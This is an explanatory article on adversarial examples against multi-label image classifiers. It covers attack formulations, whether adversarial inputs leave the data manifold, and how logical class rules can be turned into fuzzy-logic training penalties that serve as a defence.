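# Adversarial examples and the data distribution: domain-knowledge constraints in multi-label attacks

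## Multi-label classifiers, adversarial examples and three meanings of "plausible"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, a model that can assign several labels to an image might label a photograph of a cat both "cat" and "animal". An attacker could change the pixel values by amounts that most people would not notice, so that the model assigns "cat" but not "animal". Since every cat is an animal, anyone could detect the error from the labels alone, without seeing the picture.

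The check requires a model that assigns several labels to the same input, and someone who knows how the labels relate. Researchers like it because it is a defence that needs few resources. Some also take a broken rule as a sign that the altered photograph no longer resembles anything that could have appeared in the training data. This is a much stronger claim than saying the check is a useful defence, and distinguishing the two requires some terminology.

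### One score per label

A multi-label classifier gives each class its own yes-or-no score, so an input can have several labels or none. *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, writes the correct answer for an image as a string of zeros and ones, with a one for every label present. Typical uses are driving, where a street can contain both cars and people, and medical diagnosis, where a patient can have two diseases.

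The last layer of the network produces one real number per class, called the logit. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps each logit to a score between 0 and 1, and the model assigns the label if the score reaches a cut-off, usually 0.5, which corresponds to a logit of zero. Suppose the cat logit is 2.2 and the animal logit is −0.4. The scores are 0.90 and 0.40, so the model assigns the label "cat" but not "animal". This can happen because the model applies the sigmoid and the cut-off to each logit separately.

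A single-label classifier usually passes its logits through a different function, softmax, and then picks the label with the largest score. Softmax makes the scores add up to one, so one label's score can rise only if another's falls. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024) point out in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* that an attack that switches off the present label in such a classifier automatically switches on another. In a multi-label model, an attack on one label may change none, some or all of the others.

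The cut-off need not be 0.5, or even the same for every class. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate cut-off for each of 15 chest conditions, tuned on held-out data to balance missed cases against false alarms. The choice of cut-offs affects what counts as a contradiction between labels.

### Budgets and norms

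*Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples for the multi-label case. Given an input x that the model classifies correctly, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if it is close to x under some distance measure, it has the same true labels as x, and the model gets at least one label wrong.

The measure of distance is nearly always an Lₚ norm. If η is the list of changes to the individual pixel values, then

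‖η‖ₚ = (|η₁|ᵖ + |η₂|ᵖ + … + |ηₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) lists p = 2 and p = ∞ as the common choices. With p = 2 the norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the attack may use.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives 8/255 in the L∞ norm as the most common budget for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so the attacker may move each of an image's 3,072 values by up to eight steps. Moving all of them by the full amount gives an L₂ distance of about 1.74. Flipping a single value from 0 to 1 gives a smaller L₂ distance of 1, but it is about 32 times the L∞ budget. A claim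 that a model resists attack therefore means little without a norm and a radius. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes both in its definition of an adversarial example. It adds that neither norm perfectly models human perception.

Attackers also rely on the norm to keep the true labels the same, as Song and colleagues require, but it works less well for this. In practice, attackers rarely check the labels and assume that a small enough change cannot alter what the picture shows. This assumption is mostly safe for photographs but fails for tables of data. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan application. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters one entry out of many, but it also changes the right decision, so a model that then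 refuses the loan has made no error.

Medical images fall somewhere in between. Pal and colleagues altered X-rays by steering an image generator instead of editing pixels directly, then had a clinician compare the results with the originals. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in a test with one disease and for 73.8% in a test with many diseases. In roughly a quarter of the many-disease cases, the attack may therefore have changed the correct answer as well as the model's answer. The assessment was preliminary, and the team wants it repeated with several radiologists.

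### The attack as an optimization problem

The standard attack looks for the input, within budget, on which the model does worst:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Here f(x′) stands for the model's scores, y for the true labels and L for the loss, the measure of error that training reduces by adjusting the model's weights. The attack keeps those weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss.

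With an L∞ budget, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly. The attacker moves every value one small step in the direction that increases the loss, then resets any value that is more than ε from its original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest permitted value. These steps are repeated, often dozens of times. Each step uses only the sign of each gradient entry. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses that fact to explain why tiny changes can do so much damage to a model that relies on many weak features, since the attack can push all of them the wrong way at once.

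Song and colleagues turn the problem round. They fix the labels they want and look for the smallest change that produces them:

minimise ‖r‖ over r, subject to the model getting every label in A wrong and every label in B right on x + r.

The set A holds the labels to flip and B the labels to preserve. Labels in neither set may go either way.

### Which labels to attack

In a single-label problem with four classes, an attacker who only wants an error can accept any of the three wrong answers. A multi-label attacker can remove all the true labels or only some of them, and can add one false label or several. For this reason, Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, call the creation of a multi-label adversarial example "more arbitrary".

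Their toy example has four classes (cat, animal, motorbike and vehicle) and four class rules, which state which labels can or must occur together. Every cat is an animal, every motorbike is a vehicle, no vehicle is an animal, and every input belongs to at least one class. There are sixteen possible sets of labels, including the empty set, but only four satisfy all the rules: animal alone, cat with animal, vehicle alone, and motorbike with vehicle. For the photograph of the cat, fifteen of the sixteen sets are wrong, and twelve of those break a rule. An attacker who ignores the rules can easily produce one of the twelve, while one who knows them will aim for one of the other three.

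Published attacks have made very different choices here:

- Pal and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the model missed every disease that was really present, and let the other labels vary freely.
- *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (2024) went the other way and tried to make the model report as many labels as possible. This became harder as the number of labels grew, and few of the nine algorithms tested could ever switch on all of them.
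- Song and colleagues had in mind a spammer who wants a filter to pass an advertisement as harmless while still tagging it as scenery, so that it reaches people who like scenery.

The number of possible targets also grows quickly. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025), in *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, count more than 53,000 ways to choose five target labels out of 25.

An attack can also change labels outside the target set. In one image from Mahmood and Elhamifar's 2024 paper, an attack on "bicycle" succeeded, but the classifier still predicted "vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle" at every budget below 0.2. Above 0.125, the attack also changed the prediction for "person", which was not a target. Holding every other label fixed would prevent such changes, but it sometimes guarantees a contradiction. If the attacker removes "vehicle" and preserves "car", the inconsistency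 reveals the attack.

### What the attacker knows

Here, in a black-box attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model, without the class rules, and then tries them on the real target. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model. Melacci and colleagues use the terms similarly. They train the substitute on data that ideally come from the same source as the target's, and they expect a white-box attacker to exploit the rules as well.

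Other sources define these terms differently. The US standards institute NIST (2025) reserves "black-box" for attackers with minimal knowledge, who may be able to query the model, and lists access to data distributed like the training data as a typical gray-box assumption. By that standard, many substitute-model attacks are gray-box, but Dyrmishi and colleagues count attacks that transfer from a substitute as black-box.

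A white-box attack has full access to the model, but it does not necessarily use the rules about which labels belong together. Song and colleagues' white-box attacks ignore these rules, while Mahmood and Elhamifar's 2024 white-box attack takes them into account. When a paper reports that a rule-based defence survived a white-box attack, it therefore matters whether the attack used the rules.

### Coherent, feasible, plausible

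A model's output is coherent if the set of predicted labels satisfies the class rules. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, give the example of a system for radiological images that reports "stomach" without "gastrointestinal system", which they call a logical violation. A coherent prediction can still be wrong, as when the model reports only "vehicle" for the cat.

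A stricter test compares the scores and ignores the cut-off. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (2020) uses the term "hierarchy violation" for any case where a subclass scores higher than its parent class. If "cat" scores 0.9 and "animal" 0.6, the model predicts both labels at a cut-off of 0.5, which is coherent, but at 0.7 it predicts "cat" without "animal". Correctly ordered scores rule out such a contradiction only if all classes share one cut-off. If "cat" scores 0.55 against a cut-off of 0.5 and "animal" scores 0.60 against a cut-off of 0.7, the order is correct, but the model still predicts "cat" without "animal".

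A feasible input satisfies the hard rules of its domain. Dyrmishi and colleagues list the kinds that matter for tabular data: some entries cannot change (a date of birth), some have fixed ranges or types, and some depend on others. If a credit file must satisfy TotalDebt = MortgageDebt + CreditCardDebt, an attack that lowers the total without changing the parts produces an infeasible input, which a simple validation script will catch. Images have very few hard rules beyond keeping each pixel value in its permitted range, so even a square of random noise is feasible.

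An input is plausible if it is likely under the data distribution, the probability distribution from which training and ordinary test inputs come, or if it looks realistic to an informed person. For example, an applicant with a large income but no job or other source of money might be feasible, because the credit file breaks no formal rule, but implausible, because a loan officer would question it.

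Recent work on counterfactual explanations, which tell people what they would have to change to get a different decision, uses "plausible" inconsistently. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) distinguishes plausibility from feasibility. It checks feasibility against hard constraints and measures plausibility by negative log-likelihood, −log p(x), under a probability model of the favourable class, where a lower value means a more likely input. *PACE* (2026) defines plausibility as satisfying a set of symbolic constraints, which is feasibility under the definitions above. Its results suggest that an input can have both properties. On its one dataset, the mean distance to the five nearest training examples was 0.354 for inputs that respected the constraints and 0.944 for inputs from an unconstrained search.

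Those constraints apply to the input itself, whereas class rules apply to the output, so a broken class rule is less direct evidence about the input. Melacci and colleagues still treat incoherent predictions as a sign of adversarial examples that lie outside the training distribution. They reason that training enforces the rules only on the training data, so the model isn't guaranteed to follow them elsewhere. This fits the popular idea that attacks push inputs away from the region where real data lie.

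This inference can fail in both directions. A weak model can give contradictory labels to an ordinary photograph, and Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz note that many hierarchical classifiers need a correction step after prediction for this reason. In the other direction, Salvatore and colleagues produced noise-like images that single-label networks classify as "cat" with over 90% confidence. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's own networks raise the score of every parent class to at least that of its subclasses, whatever the input. If such a network gave noise a high score for "cat", it would also report "animal", and the prediction would be coherent. Whether a prediction's coherence is good evidence about the input's plausibility depends mainly on how often such cases arise in practice.

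## Why an unconstrained attack can leave the data distribution

An unconstrained attack must make the model err while keeping the change within the perturbation budget. Neither condition requires the altered input to stay within the data distribution. If an unrealistic change to a photograph causes an error with a smaller perturbation than a realistic one, the attack will usually find the unrealistic change.

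The off-manifold hypothesis is that adversarial examples normally lie outside the data distribution, and that this explains why they exist. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, summarise it as the view that networks fit the data only on the surface where the data lie and perform badly elsewhere. Some experiments support the claim about where adversarial examples lie without supporting the explanation of why models get them wrong. Melacci and colleagues treat a broken class rule as a sign of an unusual input, which relies mainly on the claim about location.

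### Data on a surface

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and almost every choice of those numbers produces noise. Only a few kinds of change turn a real photograph of a cat into another real photograph, such as the cat turning its head or the light dimming. The data manifold is the surface made up of the images that such changes produce, and its dimension is the number of independent ways an image can vary while staying on it.

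Researchers can build artificial data whose manifold they know, though nobody can write down the manifold of cat photographs. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built the FONTS dataset by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. Each image has 784 pixel values, but for a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the whole image: two for the shift, two for the shear, one for the size and one for the angle. The manifold for that letter and typeface therefore has six dimensions.

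The manifold differs slightly from the data distribution. A photograph of a cat hanging upside down from a ceiling fan lies on the manifold but is very unlikely. Real photographs also contain sensor noise and compression errors, so they fill a thin layer around the manifold, and a small enough step off the manifold may stay inside that layer.

### The cost of staying on the surface

Suppose the model's decision depends on a score s(x), which is positive when the model is right and negative when it errs. Suppose also that the model is locally linear, so that for a small change δ

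s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g·δ,

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the input and g·δ is the sum of the products of their entries. To cause an error, the attacker needs g·δ to reach −s(x). For a change of a given L₂ length, g·δ is most negative when δ points directly against g. The shortest successful change therefore has length s(x)/‖g‖.

Now split the gradient into a part a that runs along the manifold and a part b that runs across it, at right angles to a. By Pythagoras, ‖g‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖². If the attacker may move only along the manifold, b contributes nothing to g·δ, and the shortest successful change has length s(x)/‖a‖. Dividing one length by the other gives

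(shortest change along the manifold) / (shortest change in any direction) = ‖g‖/‖a‖.

A two-pixel image shows how a large b can arise. Suppose the second pixel is zero in every training image, so the manifold is the line along which only the first pixel varies. A linear model with score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can learn w₁ from the data, but w₂ is always multiplied by zero, so it keeps its random starting value. If the weights are 1 and −3, the image (0.5, 0) has a score of 0.5. To reduce the score to zero, an attacker who stays on the manifold must lower the first pixel by 0.5. An unconstrained attacker can lower the first pixel by 0.05 and raise the second by 0.15, a change of length 0.158. The ratio of the two lengths is √10, or about 3.2, which is the length of the gradient (1, −3) divided by the length of its along-manifold part. Most of the shorter change is in the second pixel, which never varies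 in the real data.

In a realistic case, an image might have 3,072 input dimensions and a data manifold of 30 dimensions. If the gradient is spread evenly over all directions, 30/3072 of its squared length lies along the manifold, so an attack confined to the manifold has to move √(3072/30), or about 10, times as far as an unconstrained one. Excluding the 30 manifold directions instead increases the required distance by only about half a percent, because the attack can still use the other 3,042.

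The even spread is an assumption, and Stutz and colleagues argue for a more extreme case. If training has made the loss equally low everywhere on the manifold near x, then moving along the manifold does not change the loss. The gradient of the loss must then be perpendicular to the manifold, so a is zero and the ratio is infinite. Trained networks only approximate this, and how closely they do so has to be measured.

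### Evidence that attacks leave the manifold

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) estimated the probability of images with PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, row by row. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the pixel values gives the probability of the whole image. The researchers trained the model on the clean images of CIFAR-10, then ranked each new image against the training images by probability. If T of the N training images are no more probable than the new one, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1), so an image less probable than all 50,000 training images would get a p-value of 1/50,001. Ordinary images should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and clean test images nearly did.

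The team then changed the pixel values of test images by up to 8 of the 255 steps, using four attacks and, for comparison, random noise. All five lowered the images' likelihood and made the p-values less evenly spread. The shift was clearest for random noise and for the attacks that made larger changes. Yet random noise lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, while every attack lowered it to 15% or less.

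An improbable input is not enough to cause an error. The linear model suggests that the change must also point sufficiently along the gradient of the classifier's score. In 3,072 dimensions, a random change typically has only about 1/√3072, or 1/55, of its length along the gradient, so it must be about 55 times as long as the best attack to move the score equally far. Almost any change takes the input off the manifold, but few directions affect the score much. Song, Nowozin and colleagues built a defence that replaces each input with a more probable image nearby, but an attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) cut its accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

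Stutz and colleagues measured distance from the data manifold instead of probability. They attacked test images with an L∞ budget of 0.3, then searched the manifold for the image closest to each adversarial example. On FONTS, the closest image was almost always the original, so the attack had moved nearly at right angles to the manifold. The search kept the letter and typeface fixed, which could only increase the measured distance. The team found the same pattern on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. The true manifold of EMNIST is unknown, so they approximated it with a flat space through the original image in the directions of 50 neighbouring training images.

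In high dimensions, however, a random change is also nearly perpendicular to any given low-dimensional subspace. For images with 784 pixels, the component perpendicular to a 50-dimensional subspace typically has about 97% of the change's length. The distances therefore confirm that attacks leave the manifold, but not that networks are especially sensitive to directions perpendicular to it.

### The dimpled manifold model

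Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that networks do develop such a sensitivity. They think the decision boundary, the set of inputs for which a classifier scores two classes equally, lies like a sheet almost flat against the entire image manifold. People often imagine it instead as a wall between, say, the cat pictures and the guacamole pictures.

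On this account, training first brings the boundary close to the manifold within a few passes through the data (the "clinging phase"). It then slowly pushes shallow dents into the boundary, so that it passes below the cats and above the guacamole (the "dimpling phase"). Shallow dents are enough if the score changes steeply away from the manifold, and training does not penalise this steepness because no training images lie there. A short step away from the manifold can then move a cat picture over the boundary into a huge region that the network labels "guacamole", although nothing in it looks like guacamole. This would also explain why most adversarial changes look like faint noise rather than features of the target class.

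Salvatore and colleagues use the term "perceptual manifold" for the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They relate the dimension of this set to the network's accuracy under attack. The set depends on the network, so it is not the same as the data manifold.

Shamir and colleagues could plot the boundary and see both phases in toy problems with two and three input dimensions. With CIFAR-10, they could only track the average distance from test images to the boundary. That distance fell during the first few passes and then levelled off, as the model predicts, but it was already small before training began.

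Their main test on images used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into k numbers and rebuild it from them. Changing each number slightly gives k directions, which together form a flat approximation of the manifold near that image. The team ran an ordinary attack, one that projected every step onto this approximation, and one that removed the along-manifold part of every step. In the table, "length ratio" is the full length of a change divided by the length of its along-manifold part. Distances are percentages of the ordinary attack's average distance.

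| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimensions (n) | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Manifold dimensions (k) | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length ratio expected of a random change, √(n/k) | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Length ratio of the ordinary attack | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Distance needed on the manifold | 364% | 623% | 570% |
| Distance needed off the manifold | 103% | 101% | 102% |

The linear formula fits these distances well. If the ordinary attack follows the gradient, the length ratio is ‖g‖/‖a‖, so the on-manifold attack should need 368%, 559% and 550% of the ordinary distance. For the off-manifold attack, the formula gives 104%, 102% and 102%. The largest discrepancy is on CIFAR-10, where the on-manifold attack may often have overshot because each step had a length of 1.2 and the average successful distance was only 1.87.

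The length ratios give much less support to the claim of special sensitivity. If networks reacted unusually strongly to movement off the manifold, the ordinary attack should have a higher length ratio than a random change. Its ratio was modestly higher on CIFAR-10 but lower on MNIST and ImageNet, where the attack moved proportionally more along the manifold than random noise would have. Attacks seem to leave the manifold in large part because nearly all the available directions lead off it.

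The measurements also depend on how good the autoencoders are. Shamir and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks. CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.88 away from their reconstructions, about 26 times the length of the ordinary attack, so the original photographs were much further from the learned surface than the attack moved them. The experiment used only the directions of the surface, not its position, but this relies on those directions still being right some distance from the surface.

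Even so, the learned directions seem to capture real structure in the data. On MNIST, the along-manifold part of an attack that turned an 8 into a 2 blackened parts of the strokes in a way that seemed to open the two loops. On CIFAR-10, an attack that turned a plane into a ship tinted the grass blue like the sea. On ImageNet, the changes were generally too small relative to the image size to have a visible effect of this kind.

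*GeoDetect* (2026) extends the idea to larger models by testing CLIP, which turns images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a shared space. The embeddings of adversarial images had more of their energy in directions where clean embeddings usually have little. The paper also derives a formula for the best attack, which multiplies each component of the embedding by λ/(v + λ), where v measures how much clean embeddings vary in that direction and λ is a positive constant. This shrinks the components that normally vary a lot and leaves the others almost unchanged. The measurements are more persuasive than the derivation, which assumes that clean embeddings lie near a manifold. However, they are measurements of embeddings, and an ordinary image can have an unusual embedding.

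Some attackers now treat leaving the data manifold as a weakness. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) pulls attacks back towards the manifold because those that leave it tend to exploit quirks of the substitute model and fail on other models. *NatADiff* (2025) generates adversarial images with a diffusion model.

### Errors on a manifold known exactly

A model that is accurate on ordinary data can still make errors on the data manifold, close to ordinary inputs, so leaving the manifold is not the whole explanation for adversarial examples. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built an example of this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*. Their data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the model has to decide which sphere a point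 is on. Since the manifold is known exactly, an attack can stay on it by rescaling the point to its original radius after every step.

A network trained on 50 million points made no errors when tested on another 20 million. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the training was repeated with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

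A theorem in the paper explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Let p be the model's accuracy on the inner sphere. The average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is then at most on the order of

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Taking this expression as the limit itself, as Gilmer and colleagues do when they plot it, an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions allows an average distance of about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises the limit only to about 0.23. In high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a small cap of errors around one pole has to reach almost that far, and most points are near its edge.

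The theorem holds for any model. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, on this dataset, typical errors are all close to correctly classified points, so adversarial examples have no special property that shows they were tampered with. If that were true of photographs, detectors based on finding off-manifold inputs would be unlikely to catch adversarial examples.

There are good reasons not to apply the sphere result directly to other data. The sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so only one direction leads off it. If the gradient were spread evenly over all directions, an attacker would have to move only about 0.1% farther to stay on the manifold, compared with ten times as far in the 30-dimensional example. Gilmer and colleagues also checked the handwritten digits of MNIST, where they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data but lies at an average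 distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So on MNIST, a small error rate does not by itself force errors to be that close.

### Errors on approximate manifolds

Stutz and colleagues looked for on-manifold errors in real data. For each class they trained a generative model with an encoder, which turns an image into a short code z, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. Their attack changes the code instead of the pixels:

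maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) over ζ, subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η.

Here dec is the decoder, ζ is the change to the code, and η is the limit on its size, set to 0.3. A separate model for each class is meant to keep the true label the same. For example, the attack removed the tail of an 8 and the collar of a pullover, whereas an ordinary attack would have added noise. Such examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

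The team then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As the classifiers made fewer errors on ordinary test images, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often. The success of ordinary attacks barely changed, except against models trained on adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are the model's usual test errors, found by a search. The link between test error and on-manifold attack success was strong on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where the generated examples were not close enough to real errors.

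Xiao and colleagues asked how much of a network's weakness comes from on-manifold errors, and their abstract reports that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. One of their two tests used generative adversarial examples (Gen-AE), which change the code of a generative model, much as in the attack by Stutz and colleagues. On networks with standard training, the strongest version reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.41%, compared with 5.39% for an ordinary attack. On MNIST and ImageNet the ordinary attack did more damage, reducing accuracy to 3.92% and 0.00%, compared with 10.74% and 0.26% for the generative attack. The generative attack's budget limited the change to the code, which can alter the pixels a lot even when it is small, while the ordinary attack's budget limited the change to the pixels themselves.

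A CIFAR-10 network trained on ordinary adversarial examples kept 50.18% accuracy under an ordinary attack but only 8.51% under the generative one. A network trained on generative examples kept 26.66% accuracy under the generative attack but only 3.21% under the ordinary one. The two attacks evidently exploit different weaknesses, and training against one leaves the network vulnerable to the other.

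Eigenspace adversarial examples (Eigen-AE) allow a fairer comparison because both attacks limit the change to the pixels by its L₂ norm. Xiao and colleagues computed the directions in which the training images of each class vary most and least. On CIFAR-10, an attack confined to the 500 directions of greatest variation reduced accuracy to 12%, while one confined to the 500 of least variation reduced it to 22%. With equal numbers of directions, those that resemble the manifold were more damaging, which fits the lower length ratios that Shamir and colleagues measured on MNIST and ImageNet. The result is consistent with the counting argument, because an unconstrained attacker can use all 3,072 directions. A flat space of 500 directions only crudely approximates a curved manifold, so an image that stays within it can still look unnatural.

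### Examples that are "excusable"

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) avoids approximations by generating all its data. Each image in its Squiggles dataset shows a curve, and the model classifies whether the curve crosses itself. A short program turns a list of numbers into the curve, then draws it as a 60-by-60-pixel image. The attacker can therefore change the numbers and stay exactly on the manifold, and the program can recompute the correct answer after every change.

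A network trained on 66 million images reached an accuracy of 98.75%. An attack on the pixels with an L₂ budget of 0.15, a change barely visible to a person, reduced this to 12.86%. The on-manifold attack was tried with nine budgets, the largest 256 times the smallest, and the most effective reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. Beyond a certain point a larger budget did not help, because large changes often altered the correct answer or made the picture easier to classify. The linear argument predicts only that an on-manifold attack needs a larger budget, but this attack mostly failed at all nine.

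The remaining errors also differed from successful attacks on the pixels, which could start from almost any image, including very easy ones. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each image was from the true boundary, the point where the curve starts or stops crossing itself. About 6% of all test images lay within the smallest distance they tried, compared with 53% of the images that the network got wrong without any attack. On-manifold adversarial examples were closer to the boundary than typical images, though not as close as ordinary errors. Many were ambiguous to people too, which is why the title calls them excusable.

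Kindermans and Staats also added random noise to the training images, which thickens the manifold until it includes small changes to the pixels. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. This is some of the best evidence that going off the manifold causes the errors, because changing what counts as ordinary data largely removed them. The remedy gets harder with more pixels. Accuracy was 88.52% at 120 by 120, with the attack budget doubled to keep the change per pixel similar. They also note that a similar approach had worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

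### How far the results conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the researchers asked different questions. Shamir and colleagues looked for the nearest error and found that the shortest path to it runs almost entirely off the manifold. Gilmer and colleagues asked whether any errors exist on the manifold and found that they do. Both findings can hold for the same network. In the experiments by Shamir and colleagues, on-manifold attacks also succeeded, at roughly four to six times the distance. Xiao and colleagues compared success rates at fixed budgets, so their result depends on what size of change to a code is treated as equal to a given change in pixels.

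It is harder to explain why accuracy was 94.8% under the best on-manifold attack on Squiggles but only 3.41% under the generative attack on CIFAR-10. Training set size probably accounts for some of the gap, since Kindermans and Staats had more than a thousand times as many images as CIFAR-10 provides, and Stutz and colleagues found that on-manifold attacks weaken as training data grow. The quality of the learned manifold may account for more. A generative model trained on photographs can produce images that are slightly unnatural, or whose correct label has changed, and the experiment would count both as successful on-manifold attacks. Nobody can check how often this happens without knowing the true manifold. Kindermans and Staats consider the off-manifold hypothesis largely sound but learning a good manifold "incredibly difficult", and they blame this difficulty for the failure of defences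 such as PixelDefend.

An adversarial example may therefore fall outside the data distribution. On FONTS and Squiggles, where the manifold is known and has far fewer dimensions than the image, unconstrained attacks nearly always left it. For photographs, every measurement relies on a learned approximation of the manifold, and a small step off it may be no larger than ordinary camera noise. Some errors also lie on the manifold, so an attack can find them without producing an unusual input.

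These experiments used single-label classifiers and did not record whether predictions broke a class rule, so they do not show how reliably a broken rule indicates an off-manifold input.

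## Turning class rules into a training penalty

If a model often breaks a class rule on clean photographs, a broken rule is weak evidence that a photograph has been altered. Melacci and colleagues (posted 2020, published 2022) train the model to follow the rules as well as to predict the labels. They turn each rule into a formula that measures how badly the model's scores break it, and train the model to reduce that amount along with the ordinary loss.

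### From a rule to a penalty

The method starts with rules in first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every cat is an animal":

∀x: cat(x) ⇒ animal(x).

This means "for every input x, if x is a cat, then x is an animal". In ordinary logic, cat(x) is either true or false. A classifier produces a score such as 0.9 instead, so the conversion needs a logic in which statements can be partly true. One option is fuzzy logic, where truth values run from 0 to 1. It was not designed for training neural networks, but *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) notes that it suits them because its operators often have a gradient almost everywhere.

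The main choice is how to calculate "and". A t-norm is a function T that does this for two truth values. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, require that the order and grouping of the inputs not matter, that raising an input never lower the result, and that T(1, a) equal a. Melacci and colleagues use the product t-norm, which gives "a and b" the truth value ab. "Not a" has the truth value 1 − a.

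These two operations are enough to convert any of the rules. The rule "v and z imply u" fails only when v and z hold and u does not, so it means the same as "not (v and z and not u)". If f_v, f_z and f_u are the model's scores for the three classes, the rule's truth value is

1 − f_v f_z (1 − f_u).

The penalty is one minus the truth value, which leaves f_v f_z (1 − f_u). The rule "at least one of a, b and c holds" fails only when all three are absent, so its penalty is (1 − f_a)(1 − f_b)(1 − f_c).

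The table gives the penalties under the four rules of the cat-and-motorbike example for four sets of scores, each listed in the order cat, animal, motorbike, vehicle.

| Rule | Penalty | 0.9, 0.2, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.95, 0.97, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.97 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every cat is an animal | cat × (1 − animal) | 0.72 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.25 |
| Every motorbike is a vehicle | motorbike × (1 − vehicle) | 0.045 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
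| No vehicle is an animal | vehicle × animal | 0.02 | 0.029 | 0.019 | 0.25 |
| At least one class holds | product of the four (1 − score) terms | 0.068 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.063 |
| Total | | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.81 |

The first set of scores is high for "cat" but low for "animal", and the rule this breaks contributes nearly all of the total. The second set is consistent, and its total is only 0.08. The third set is completely wrong if the photograph shows a cat, but its total is slightly lower still because the penalty measures only whether the labels fit together. In the last set, every label has an intermediate score, and the total is almost as high as in the first set. A high total can therefore reflect uncertainty rather than contradictory predictions.

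The constraint loss φ combines the penalties over all rules and images:

φ = (1/N) Σⱼ Σₕ μₕ pₕ(xⱼ).

N is the number of images, pₕ(xⱼ) is the penalty for rule h on image j, and μₕ is the weight of that rule. The rules should hold for every x, but nobody can check every possible input, so the formula averages over the N images instead.

A strict conversion would also join the rules with "and", multiplying their truth values. For the first set of scores, that gives 0.28 × 0.955 × 0.98 × 0.932, or about 0.24. But multiplying shrinks the gradient for one rule when the model breaks another. Adding the penalties avoids this and lets the designer give some rules more weight.

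### The training objective

Training adjusts the network's weights W to

minimise L(W) + λφ(W),

where L is the ordinary loss on the labels that are available and λ sets the importance of the rules. Melacci and colleagues tried eight values of λ between 0.01 and 100, and used cross-validation to choose the one that gave the best classification.

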